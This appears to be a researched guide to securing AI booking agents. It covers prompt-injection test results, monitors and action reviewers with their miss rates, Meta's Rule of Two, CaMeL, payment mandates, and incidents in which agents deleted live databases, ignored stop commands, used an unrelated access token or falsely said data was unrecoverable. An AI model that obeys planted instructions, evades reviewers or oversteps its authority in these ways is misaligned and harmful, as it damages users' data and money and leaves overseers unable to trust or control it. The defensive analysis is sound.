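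OpenAI tested both defences on Operator with 31 scenarios that software could check automatically. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them with no mitigation, 47% with written instructions alone and 23% with the final, trained model. Every scenario had fooled some older version of the model, so these rates are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed in ordinary browsing. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures and judged only one truly concerning. Still, about seven of the 31 attacks worked on the final model, which is too many for an agent that has a user's passport number.

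When OpenAI moved Operator to the o3 model four months later, the rate fell from 23% to 20%. The test had 31 scenarios, so the difference is about one scenario, which is weak evidence of improvement.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training agents on more attacks had left them easier to hijack, and warned that a larger collection may contain the same attack over and over. A developer who counts the attacks without checking how much they differ could therefore overestimate how many kinds of attack the collection covers.

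### Monitors that watch the run

Operator also had a separate monitor that checked the current screen and paused the run if it detected a possible prompt injection, so the user could decide whether to continue. OpenAI called this monitor the primary layer of defence, ahead of the model's resistance to injections.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers tried to break the system. The monitor caught all but one (99% recall), and the one it missed was a borderline attempt that failed against Operator anyway. Nine in ten of its alarms in the test were correct (90% precision). It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about 0.34%.

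At that false alarm rate, a booking that passes through 30 screens would have about a 10% chance of at least one needless pause. As with refusals, most alarms in everyday use would be false, because attacks are rare. If one screen in 10,000 carried an attack (an invented rate), 10,000 screens would produce about one correct alarm and 34 false ones. A false pause disrupts the user less than a wrong refusal, since the run can resume after a glance, but like an unnecessary confirmation, it makes the user less attentive to the next pause.

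The monitor's 99% recall should be read with some caution, because recall is measured only on known attacks. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the figure from 79% to 99% within a day. Developers can update a monitor this quickly without retraining the agent, which is a real advantage. But the day before, the monitor was missing about a fifth of the attacks it would soon catch.

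Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, has two checks. Programs called probes scan a page or email before Claude acts on it. If a probe finds a likely attack, the system warns Claude to be suspicious and, if necessary, to check with the user. A classifier then compares Claude's next action with the user's original request and blocks the action if they don't match.

The second check can work without recognising the attack. Sending a passport scan to an unknown address isn't part of "book a flight and a hotel", whatever led the agent to try it. The check is weaker when the harmful action resembles the task. Typing a passport number into a hotel's booking form is an ordinary step, so the classifier would have to detect that the form belongs to someone else. It would probably also let the agent pick the hotel with the planted sentence, since the user wanted it to pick a hotel.

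### Meta's Rule of Two

Training and monitors both depend on a model recognising something suspicious. A developer can instead arrange the system so that an agent that has read a stranger's text can't do much harm even if it obeys. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple rule for use until developers can detect injections reliably. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

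- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can steal data only if their text reaches the agent, the agent can access something valuable, and the data can be sent out. If a task can't be done without all three, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

To complete the Lisbon task, the agent has to read hotel pages, know the passport number and make bookings. The developer can remove any one of these three, but the agent can then do only part of the task.

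| What the developer removes | How the Lisbon agent then works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Uses only suppliers and text that the developer has vetted | Small hotels, guest reviews and most of the web |
| Private data | Searches in a clean browser with no logins, passport or card | The booking itself, which the user has to complete |
| Free action | Reads anything and knows the user's details, but needs approval for each booking or message | Time, and protection whenever the user approves without reading |

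The first option is harder than it looks, because a hotel description may reach the agent in a structured field from a reputable booking interface and still be whatever the hotel's owner wrote.

Meta chooses the third option for its example of a travel assistant. A person confirms every reservation and deposit. The agent can't open web addresses it has composed itself, because an address can contain private data and opening it sends that data to the site's owner. OpenAI also counts a visit to such an address as sending the data.

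Because the rule applies to each session separately, splitting the work makes it less restrictive. One session could search the open web without the user's private details and pass on only a hotel's identifier, the dates and the price. A second session, which has never seen the other hotels' pages, could then use the passport and card. The user should still approve the payment, because this session has to read the chosen hotel's checkout page, but text from the 29 other hotels could no longer influence how the agent uses the passport number.

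Meta acknowledges that some useful agents fit the rule badly, especially those that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It also doesn't claim that the rule prevents lesser harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. Recommending the hotel with the planted sentence is one of those harms. An agent can do this while following the rule perfectly, and the user will approve the booking because the room and price are real.

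### CaMeL and plans that a page can't rewrite

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates the text that determines the agent's actions from the text that only supplies information. It extends the idea of writing the whole plan before reading any pages. For the Lisbon trip, it would work roughly like this.

1. One model sees the user's request but no web pages. It writes a short program: find flights for these dates, find hotels within 1.5 km, choose the cheapest suitable pair, ask for approval, book.
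2. Another model reads the hotel pages and extracts values such as the price and the cancellation deadline. It has no tools, so it can't book or send anything, whatever it reads.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks the developer's rules before each action.

A rule might allow the passport number to go only to the airline the user approved. Another might forbid sending a private file to an email address taken from a web page. If a hotel page contains an order to email the passport scan somewhere, the order reaches only the model without tools. The program has no step for sending the scan, and the page cannot add one.

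This is a much stronger guarantee than a low failure rate, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement about what looks suspicious. It still depends on somebody writing rules that are strict enough to keep data from getting out, but not so strict that the agent asks the user about harmless steps.

The design also makes the agent less capable and uses more computation. In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. Part of the lost capability comes from fixing the plan in advance. If the hotel's site unexpectedly requires a phone call to confirm late arrivals, the program has no step for it. The design is easiest to apply when each tool has fixed fields, as in an airline's booking interface. On an ordinary website, the agent can't decide where to click until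 it has seen the page, so the developer has to let untrusted content influence at least some actions.

CaMeL doesn't fully solve the problem of the boastful hotel either. The planted sentence can't add an action, but if the program asks the reading model which hotel is best, the sentence may affect the answer. The developer can prevent this by having the reading model extract only the price, distance and cancellation terms, and letting ordinary code rank the hotels. But the agent could then no longer consider a review that mentions building work next door. A hotel could also lie about its distance from the congress centre, though that can be checked on a map.

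### Figures from 2026

Claude in Chrome has all three properties in Meta's rule, since it reads any page, uses the user's existing logins and can now act without approval for each step. Its safety therefore depends on whether its automated checks are reliable enough to replace a person. Anthropic tested them in 2026 with attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Model | Extra safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
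|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probes available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Current probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The older probes barely helped protect Opus 4.5. Most of the progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 seems to have come from the model itself, and the current safeguards stopped the remaining attacks on Opus 5. Anthropic reports the new probes and the classifier together, so we can't tell which did more. All the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios.

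Fable 5's successors are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. It also reports that, in a separate test of the model's behaviour, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That weakness is relevant to an agent that may read a message claiming that the user has already agreed.

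OpenAI and Google have published less than Anthropic. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.x. Anthropic had tested injections in four settings, including browsers. OpenAI had tested only connectors, which link a model to other apps, and gave a single score against known attacks. Google had published no injection results. Both companies have released newer models since those spring 2026 documents, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 resists a hostile page. A missing figure isn't evidence that a model resists injections well or badly.

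### Why the rates can't be compared

Browser agents have probably become much safer since 2025, but comparing Operator's 23% from that year with Opus 5's 3.8% doesn't show by how much. Even for Opus 5 alone, results vary with the test. On the browser test that Anthropic developed for its 2025 pilot, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, even without the probes and classifier. On the newer test, 3.8% did. In a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

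Test results depend most on the choice of attacks. OpenAI built its set from scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of its model, while Anthropic retired its older test because it had become too easy. Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow, which safeguards they switch on and how they decide whether an attack has worked. Anthropic switched to a grader that produces fewer false positives between 2025 and 2026, so some of the apparent progress could come from the change in grading.

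Testers also differ in whether they calculate the success rate from all planted attacks or only from those the agent encounters. Some attacks never reach the model because the agent doesn't open the page that contains them. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 attacks for each of two agents. The first encounters 500 and obeys 50, while the second encounters 900 and obeys 72. The second agent looks safer as a share of attacks encountered (8% against 10%), but the first looks safer as a share of all planted attacks (5% against 7.2%). Anthropic's own results include a similar case, in which fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the newer models, but those that reached it had the highest success rate.

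A developer should therefore test the finished agent. For the Lisbon agent, the developer could run the same hotel search many times, with and without a planted sentence in one listing, and check whether the agent chooses that hotel more often when the sentence is present. The test is harmless, and it measures the effect on this agent, in this harness, with its safeguards on.

### Why a low rate still matters

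Unlike a user, who makes a booking once, an attacker can keep trying with almost no effort and needs to succeed only once. The pass@k formula therefore gives the attacker's chance of success, which rises with the number of attempts, k. The table applies it to two of the rates above, assuming independent attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
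| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack in a given situation tends to resist similar ones. In figures VentureBeat cites from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attempt against a model operating a screen without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been almost 100% after about 25. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. The Gray Swan results suggest that newer models do much better, but those results cover only 15 attempts.

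If 100,000 agents read a hotel listing and 0.3% of them obey a single sentence that an attacker put in it, about 300 users are affected on average, whether or not the agents' failures are independent. The 0.3% comes from a test with strong attacks, and most attackers will be less skilled, but a popular listing can reach far more than 100,000 agents.

The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one independent trial, the 3/n rule implies that the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and Anthropic still calls it a moving target.

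The developer should therefore assume that some planted instruction will eventually work, and decide in advance what a hijacked agent would be able to do. Confirmations help as a last check if they show who will receive the money or data, and spending caps and restricted logins reduce what an attacker can gain. If the 300 hijacked agents can only recommend a hotel, the travellers get slightly worse rooms, but if each agent can send a passport scan without asking, the attacker gets 300 scans.

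## Limiting what the agent can spend and reach

If the agent pays with a card capped at $1,500, the card issuer's software declines any charge that would exceed the cap. That software doesn't process the conversation, so text on a hotel page can't affect its decision. If the developer instead writes "never spend more than $1,500 on this trip" into the model's instructions, the model may misread the sentence, lose track of it in a long conversation or act on a web page's claim that the limit has changed. In OpenAI's tests, a written policy reduced unauthorised transactions but didn't eliminate them.

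Limits of this kind contain honest mistakes as well as prompt injections, and they work even if nobody has noticed that something is wrong.

### Capped and single-use cards

A virtual card is a card number that exists only in software and charges a real account. Travel companies already pay suppliers this way, and Mastercard offers them virtual numbers with controls on where, when and for how much each one can be used.

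One card with a $1,500 cap would prevent overspending on the Lisbon trip, but a hijacked agent could still pay the whole $1,500 to a fake travel agency. Two cards are safer: one that works once, at the airline, for up to $780, and one that works only at the hotel, for up to $480. The single-use card also blocks duplicate purchases. If the flight cost $700, an agent could buy it twice with the $1,500 card, but the second payment would fail on the single-use card.

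Many hotels, however, take a card number to guarantee the room and charge it on arrival. If the number has expired by 10 March, the traveller may lose the room. The number given to the hotel should therefore stay valid until the end of the stay.

Separate limits can also add up to more than the user intended. An agent that may spend $800 at each of three sellers can spend $2,400 in total. According to its developer documentation, the payments company Dakota requires an overall ceiling whenever someone adds a payee to an agent's spending rule. It always allows removing a payee, since that can only lower what the agent may spend. Similarly, the harness can tighten other limits automatically, but only the user should be able to loosen them, on a screen the agent can't operate.

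A spending cap on the agent's card also doesn't limit other ways to pay. The user's airline account may contain another saved card and 60,000 air miles, and an agent logged in to that account could use both.

### Sites, accounts and logins

A list of permitted sites limits where the agent can go. The harness checks each address against the list before the browser opens it, so it blocks new fake sites that a list of forbidden sites would miss. The list can be long while the agent is only searching, but once the agent has the user's passport number, the list should shrink to the airline, the hotel and the companies that handle their payments.

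Those payment companies are easy to leave off the list because a small hotel's "book now" button often leads to another company's site, and the bank's security check may appear on a third. If the list omits either site, the booking fails at the last step. The list also doesn't protect against hostile text on a permitted site, such as in a hotel description on a well-known travel site.

A browser profile stores cookies, saved passwords and open logins, so an agent that works in the user's everyday profile may already be logged in to a bank and an employer's systems. Claude in Chrome has this weakness, while a dot's cloud browser is separate from the logins on the user's laptop. A developer can also give the agent its own email address for bookings, so that it can check the airline's confirmation without opening the user's main inbox.

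Where the agent does need the user's accounts, it should have read-only access unless the task requires more. It has to read the calendar to find the meeting on the afternoon of 10 March, but it doesn't have to delete anything. Read-only access to an inbox is still risky, because password-reset links and login codes arrive by email, and an agent that can read them could get into accounts the user never meant to share. The harness can reduce this risk by passing the agent only messages from the airline and the hotel.

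The model also doesn't need access to passwords. It can have the harness log in to the airline's site. The harness checks that the address is the airline's, takes the password from a password manager, fills it in and returns a screenshot of the next page. The model therefore can't leak the password, but it can still misuse the account once it is logged in, for example by cancelling another trip. The harness should therefore block account changes that have nothing to do with the booking.

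### From the user's approval to the payment

A card limit controls the amount and perhaps the seller, but a $480 charge from the right hotel could still be for the wrong room. A purchase mandate also records what the user agreed to buy. The most detailed public design for such mandates is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The alliance announced the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land.

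AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps when the user is present. For the Lisbon flight, they would be:

1. The agent fills a basket on the airline's system. The airline returns a checkout with the items and the price, and signs it digitally so that any later change is detectable.
2. The agent prepares two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card.
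3. A separate approval screen shows the contents to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The software behind the screen then signs both mandates.
4. The card's provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token, which stands in for the card number.
5. The airline compares the checkout mandate with the current basket and rejects the purchase if they differ.
6. The airline's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
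7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the checkout. If the price or the flight changes, the code changes too, so the agent cannot get approval for one basket and pay for another.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. No language model may run the approval screen, and every check must run in ordinary, predictable code, even at a company that uses AI elsewhere in its sales process. However, the agent still prepares what the user sees, and the protocol doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so a mandate proves that the user approved something but may not match what they meant.

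### Approving limits in advance

Version 0.2 of AP2 added support for payments made with no human present. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits instead of listing the exact items to buy. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key, and the seller and the card's provider check it against the user's limits.

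This would solve the problem of a fare that may rise overnight, because the user could approve a ticket from one airline for up to $850 before going to bed. AP2 recommends that such a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows one shop to charge up to $200 within an hour, and the agent spends $199.

A payment mandate can limit the payee, the card, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the number of payments and the payment date. The payment date is the day the money moves, so limiting it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a flight on the wrong date. The checkout mandate has to do that, and according to Eco, whose help pages explain the protocol, it can restrict the sellers and the items. The user could approve a specific flight on 9 March at any price up to $850. Developers can also define new limits, such as a range of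 travel dates, but the seller's software has to support them. If the seller can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

Currency and units both need testing before anyone relies on these limits. A payment must be in the same currency as the limit, so a Lisbon hotel's charge in euros would fail a limit set in dollars. The units are easy to confuse because AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it states no unit for the total budget. If one company's software writes $1,500 as 150,000 cents and another's reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $150,000. A test payment just above the intended limit would expose the error.

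### A live flight booking

On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes how the companies divided the work. Booked AI's agent fetched a major airline's live offers through Travelport. The user checked the flight and fare in a conversation, then approved the specific booking and amount. Basis Theory kept the card details in a vault, and Mastercard's payment service used a token, so the agent never saw the card number. Travelport's and the airline's systems then issued the ticket.

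Verifiable Intent, a standard Mastercard developed with Google, ties the user's approval to the transaction. If the transaction doesn't match what the user approved, the payment doesn't go through, and any later purchase needs new approval. Fourez (2026) explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that a record links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. Each company sees only the details it needs. The record could also serve as evidence in a dispute over the charge.

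The booking was a demonstration, and the companies haven't named the airline, the price or a launch date. One successful purchase shows that the parts can work together with an airline's existing systems, but it is little evidence of how reliably they would stop a wrong purchase. Testing that would require a series of deliberately mismatched purchase attempts.

### ChatGPT Wallet and the approvals compared

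OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet the next day and called it the first wallet that both hides the user's card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Pogorelec (2026) describes the process in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Before each payment, the wallet shows the order's contents, its cost and the card to be charged, and the user confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network issues a token with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card.

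| System | What the user approves | When |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | The finished basket and payment | At each checkout |
| AP2, user absent | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay | Once, before the agent shops |
| Travelport demonstration | A specific booking and amount | Before each payment |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The items, total and card | Before each purchase |

For the Lisbon trip, the wallet would require one security check for the flight and another for the hotel if it charges at booking. AP2 could need only one approval in advance, but the user would not see the finished bookings before the agent paid. OpenAI also expects that users will later pre-approve purchases within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods", according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

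AP2 also requires the seller's software to sign checkouts and verify mandates, while the wallet's tokens work with existing checkouts. That makes the wallet easier to introduce, but AP2 lets the seller detect changes to the basket after the user has approved it.

A fingerprint confirms who approved a purchase, but not whether they read the details. Hiding the card number behind a token doesn't cap spending by itself, so developers should check whether the token works only for the approved seller and amount.

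### The Lisbon trip with a mandate

Suppose the user has approved the $780 flight and three hotel nights for $480. The table compares a single card capped at $1,500 with separate mandates for the two purchases.

| What goes wrong | Card capped at $1,500 | Mandates |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to $812 after approval | Pays | Block |
| The agent adds a fourth night after approval, for $640 in total | Pays | Block |
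| The agent switches to a fake hotel site after approval | Pays | Block |
| The agent tries to buy a second $780 ticket | Blocks | Block |
| The user approved four nights by mistake | Pays | Pay |
| The user approved a February flight by mistake | Pays | Pay |

The mandates catch every change made after approval, including the extra hotel night. But if the agent mistakenly copied 9 March into the hotel search and the user approved four nights for $640 without noticing, the hotel's basket matches the mandate, so every check passes and the user pays for the unused night.

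A stricter mandate wouldn't easily fix this, because the error is a mismatch between two purchases and each seller verifies only its own. The hotel has no reason to know when the flight lands, and under AP2 agents are supposed to disclose only what each check requires. The harness has both bookings, so it still has to check the dates itself before requesting approval.

Mandates also cover only purchases. They wouldn't stop the agent from sending the passport number to the wrong company, so the limits on sites and accounts are still necessary.

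### What tighter limits cost

Each limit occasionally blocks a legitimate booking, so adding limits makes more bookings fail. If five independent limits each block 2% of legitimate bookings by mistake (an invented rate), about one legitimate booking in ten will fail. CaMeL's restrictions caused a similar drop in completed tasks.

Card payments for flights already fail fairly often when people make them. In a survey by IATA, the airlines' trade association, presented in Hoyles's *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, a quarter of passengers reported a recent card decline when buying an airline ticket. Almost one in four of those, or roughly 6% of all passengers surveyed, bought elsewhere or gave up. Agents' payments may fail more often at first, since OpenAI warns that sellers' fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI is working with fraud-detection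 and payment companies to help them recognise these purchases.

A small margin can prevent many interruptions. If the user approves up to 5% above each quoted price, the flight can cost up to $819 and the hotel up to $504. The rise to $812 would then go through without another question. The trip could cost at most $1,323, so the user agrees in advance to risk paying $63 more than the quoted total. A margin makes less sense for the seller or the travel dates, because a similar seller or a nearby date would still be wrong.

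An agent whose card is declined may try the card saved in the airline account or look for another seller that accepts the payment. The harness should stop the agent when a payment is declined, tell the user which limit caused the decline and offer a way to change that limit.

The developer can check whether the limits are worthwhile by running the same test bookings with and without them. Suppose that in 300 bookings the limits prevent six wrong payments averaging $480 and block 15 correct bookings, each of which takes $3 worth of the user's time to fix. The limits then save $2,880 and cost $45. If the list of permitted sites caused 12 of the 15 blocks, the developer should add the missing payment pages to it and keep the card limits unchanged.

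## Letting the agent run without step-by-step approval

In unattended running, an agent works without a person approving or watching each step. Users may be tempted to allow this because card limits and purchase mandates work equally well at any hour. For example, a user might ask the agent on Friday evening to keep looking for a better hotel in Lisbon, switch the reservation if it finds one, and report on Saturday.

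### What changes when nobody watches

When nobody approves each step, an agent's error can go unnoticed until it is harder to fix. If the agent books the wrong nights an hour before the hotel's free-cancellation deadline, a user who is watching can still cancel for free, but one who reads the summary the next morning can't. By then, the agent may also have ordered an airport transfer for the wrong day and emailed the wrong dates to a colleague.

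An agent can also lose its early instructions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits "don't book anything non-refundable", the model continues with no record of that instruction.

The third change is that nobody is there to object when the agent goes beyond its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than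 the user would approve. A booking agent might likewise cancel a colleague's reservation because the surname matches.

### Three agents that deleted data

The best-known accidents of this kind involve deleted data rather than travel. Most public accounts come from the people affected, and the agents' later explanations are weak evidence of what caused the deletions.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that emptied the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent worked directly on the live data. The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.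 Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to review her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that users install on their own computers. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going after she used her phone to tell it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end the program. Mail services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks, so much of the damage was probably reversible. She lacked a block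 on deletion that didn't depend on the conversation, and a reliable way to stop the agent remotely.

The most serious case came in April 2026. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, was using an agent in the code editor Cursor for a routine job in a test environment, under written rules against destructive commands. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agent, running Claude Opus, deleted the company's whole live database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Crane reported that the agent had run into a credentials problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The token had been created for managing web addresses but could delete anything, the provider's interface didn't ask for confirmation, and the backups were stored with the live data. Crane's newest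 separate backup was three months old. The provider later restored the data from its own copies.

All three users had told the agent not to do what it did. Compaction explains only one of the cases, so better memory alone wouldn't have prevented all three. Limits outside the model would have helped in every case: a test database for Lemkin, read-only inbox access for Yue, and a token restricted to web addresses for Crane.

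Lambert draws a similar conclusion and built a personal assistant accordingly. Unless a tool is explicitly marked read-only, the assistant's harness assumes it can change something and runs the model's call only if the user approves that exact call within ten minutes. Scheduled changes run in ordinary code with no model involved. Lambert believes this design would have prevented both the OpenClaw and the Cursor deletions. That is probably right, but a coding agent does nearly everything through one command line, which couldn't be marked read-only. The user would have to approve almost every command and might approve a destructive one out of habit. The design suits a travel agent better because only a few of its steps change anything, though the agent couldn't switch hotels while the user is asleep.

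### How much freedom users give

The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, found that among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that it came from users giving the agent more freedom as well as from models becoming more capable.

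The Decoder reported that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the share at over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, which works only when someone is there to watch.

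Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) points out that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some people may simply have changed a setting they never liked. The figures are also weak evidence of how much freedom people would give a booking agent, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a traveller can't get back the money for a non-refundable fare.

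Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Without an automated check, then, many users would realistically run the agent unchecked.

Users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and people may also reject a plan just to refine it. Still, the gap suggests that an agent booking travel overnight should present its plan before the user goes to bed, including what it may reserve, at what price and until when.

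### How dots divide the work

According to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI's dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but they can't change anything during this unprompted research. In an example from OpenAI, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts the refund request only after the user approves. For the Lisbon trip, a dot could likewise find a cheaper room overnight and have the switch ready for approval in the morning.

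OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls that apply before a dot acts. Users set their general preferences in Custom Rules, and a separate check covers the particular step the dot is about to take.

A rule helps only if it is specific enough to check an action against. "Handle my travel" could permit nearly anything. A better rule for Lisbon would be "Until 6 March, you may reserve a room with free cancellation within 1.5 km of the congress centre, for 10 to 13 March, at up to $160 a night. Tell me before you cancel the old one." It names the action, the limits and an end date. A developer who builds a similar feature should turn the dates and the price into settings that the harness enforces, because a rule given to the model only as text can fail, as Yue's did.

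Reading can also become riskier as a dot gains access to more accounts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots have been able to sign in to websites with ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password since 2 December. Read-only research inside a logged-in airline account exposes more than a public fare search does, even if the dot buys nothing.

OpenAI handles approval differently in the workspace agents it sells to businesses. Actions that change something are set to "Always ask" by default, and the builder may be able to choose "Never ask" or custom approval for particular actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business*. For a travel desk, custom approval would be the sensible choice, letting the agent make refundable reservations on its own and holding everything else for approval.

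### Automated reviewers and their errors

An automated reviewer is a second model or program that checks a proposed action before the harness carries it out. OpenAI has published error rates for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and needs permission for anything beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the user would have been prompted about each of the other 720. The reviewer examined them instead and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the remaining three.

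Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code is auto mode. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead immediately, and a reviewing model checks everything else. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the outside content so that instructions planted in it can't reach the reviewer.

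The review has two stages. A quick first stage outputs only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower second stage uses reasoning to recheck the flagged actions. This cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because the second stage sometimes cleared actions the first had rightly flagged.

The table collects the published rates for both companies' reviewers.

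| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, real actions by Anthropic's staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode, planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |
| Claude Code auto mode, outside test | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Codex Auto-review, invented overeager actions | 9.7% | At most about 0.9% |

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the outside test, which used 128 versions of four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. According to the article, 51 of those never reached the reviewing model because the harness had classed them as routine. The model reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and failed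 to block 64 of them, or 70%.

The gap between 17% and 81% comes largely from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could be about 9% to 30%. An employee had rejected those actions or somebody had flagged them later, so they were probably easier to recognise. The outside test included many vague requests, where people may disagree about what the user authorised, and another Claude model did much of the grading. With rates this far apart, a developer can't assume a published rate will hold for a different kind of task, such as catching wrong hotel bookings.

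Vague permission also caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The reviewer usually recognised the danger but accepted something the user had said as consent when it didn't cover the action. For example, the reviewer took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer checking a travel-booking agent could make the same mistake with "sort out the hotel", which doesn't make clear whether the agent may cancel a paid room.

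Cursor, whose software was involved in Crane's case, now has a reviewer too. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures measure inconvenience, and a reviewer that missed every dangerous action could have the same ones. Gomes and McPeak's team also ran the same cases through the reviewer repeatedly to find any that it sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, which usually meant that the policy was unclear. Developers can run this test on any reviewer at little expense.

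### Whether a reviewer is better than a person

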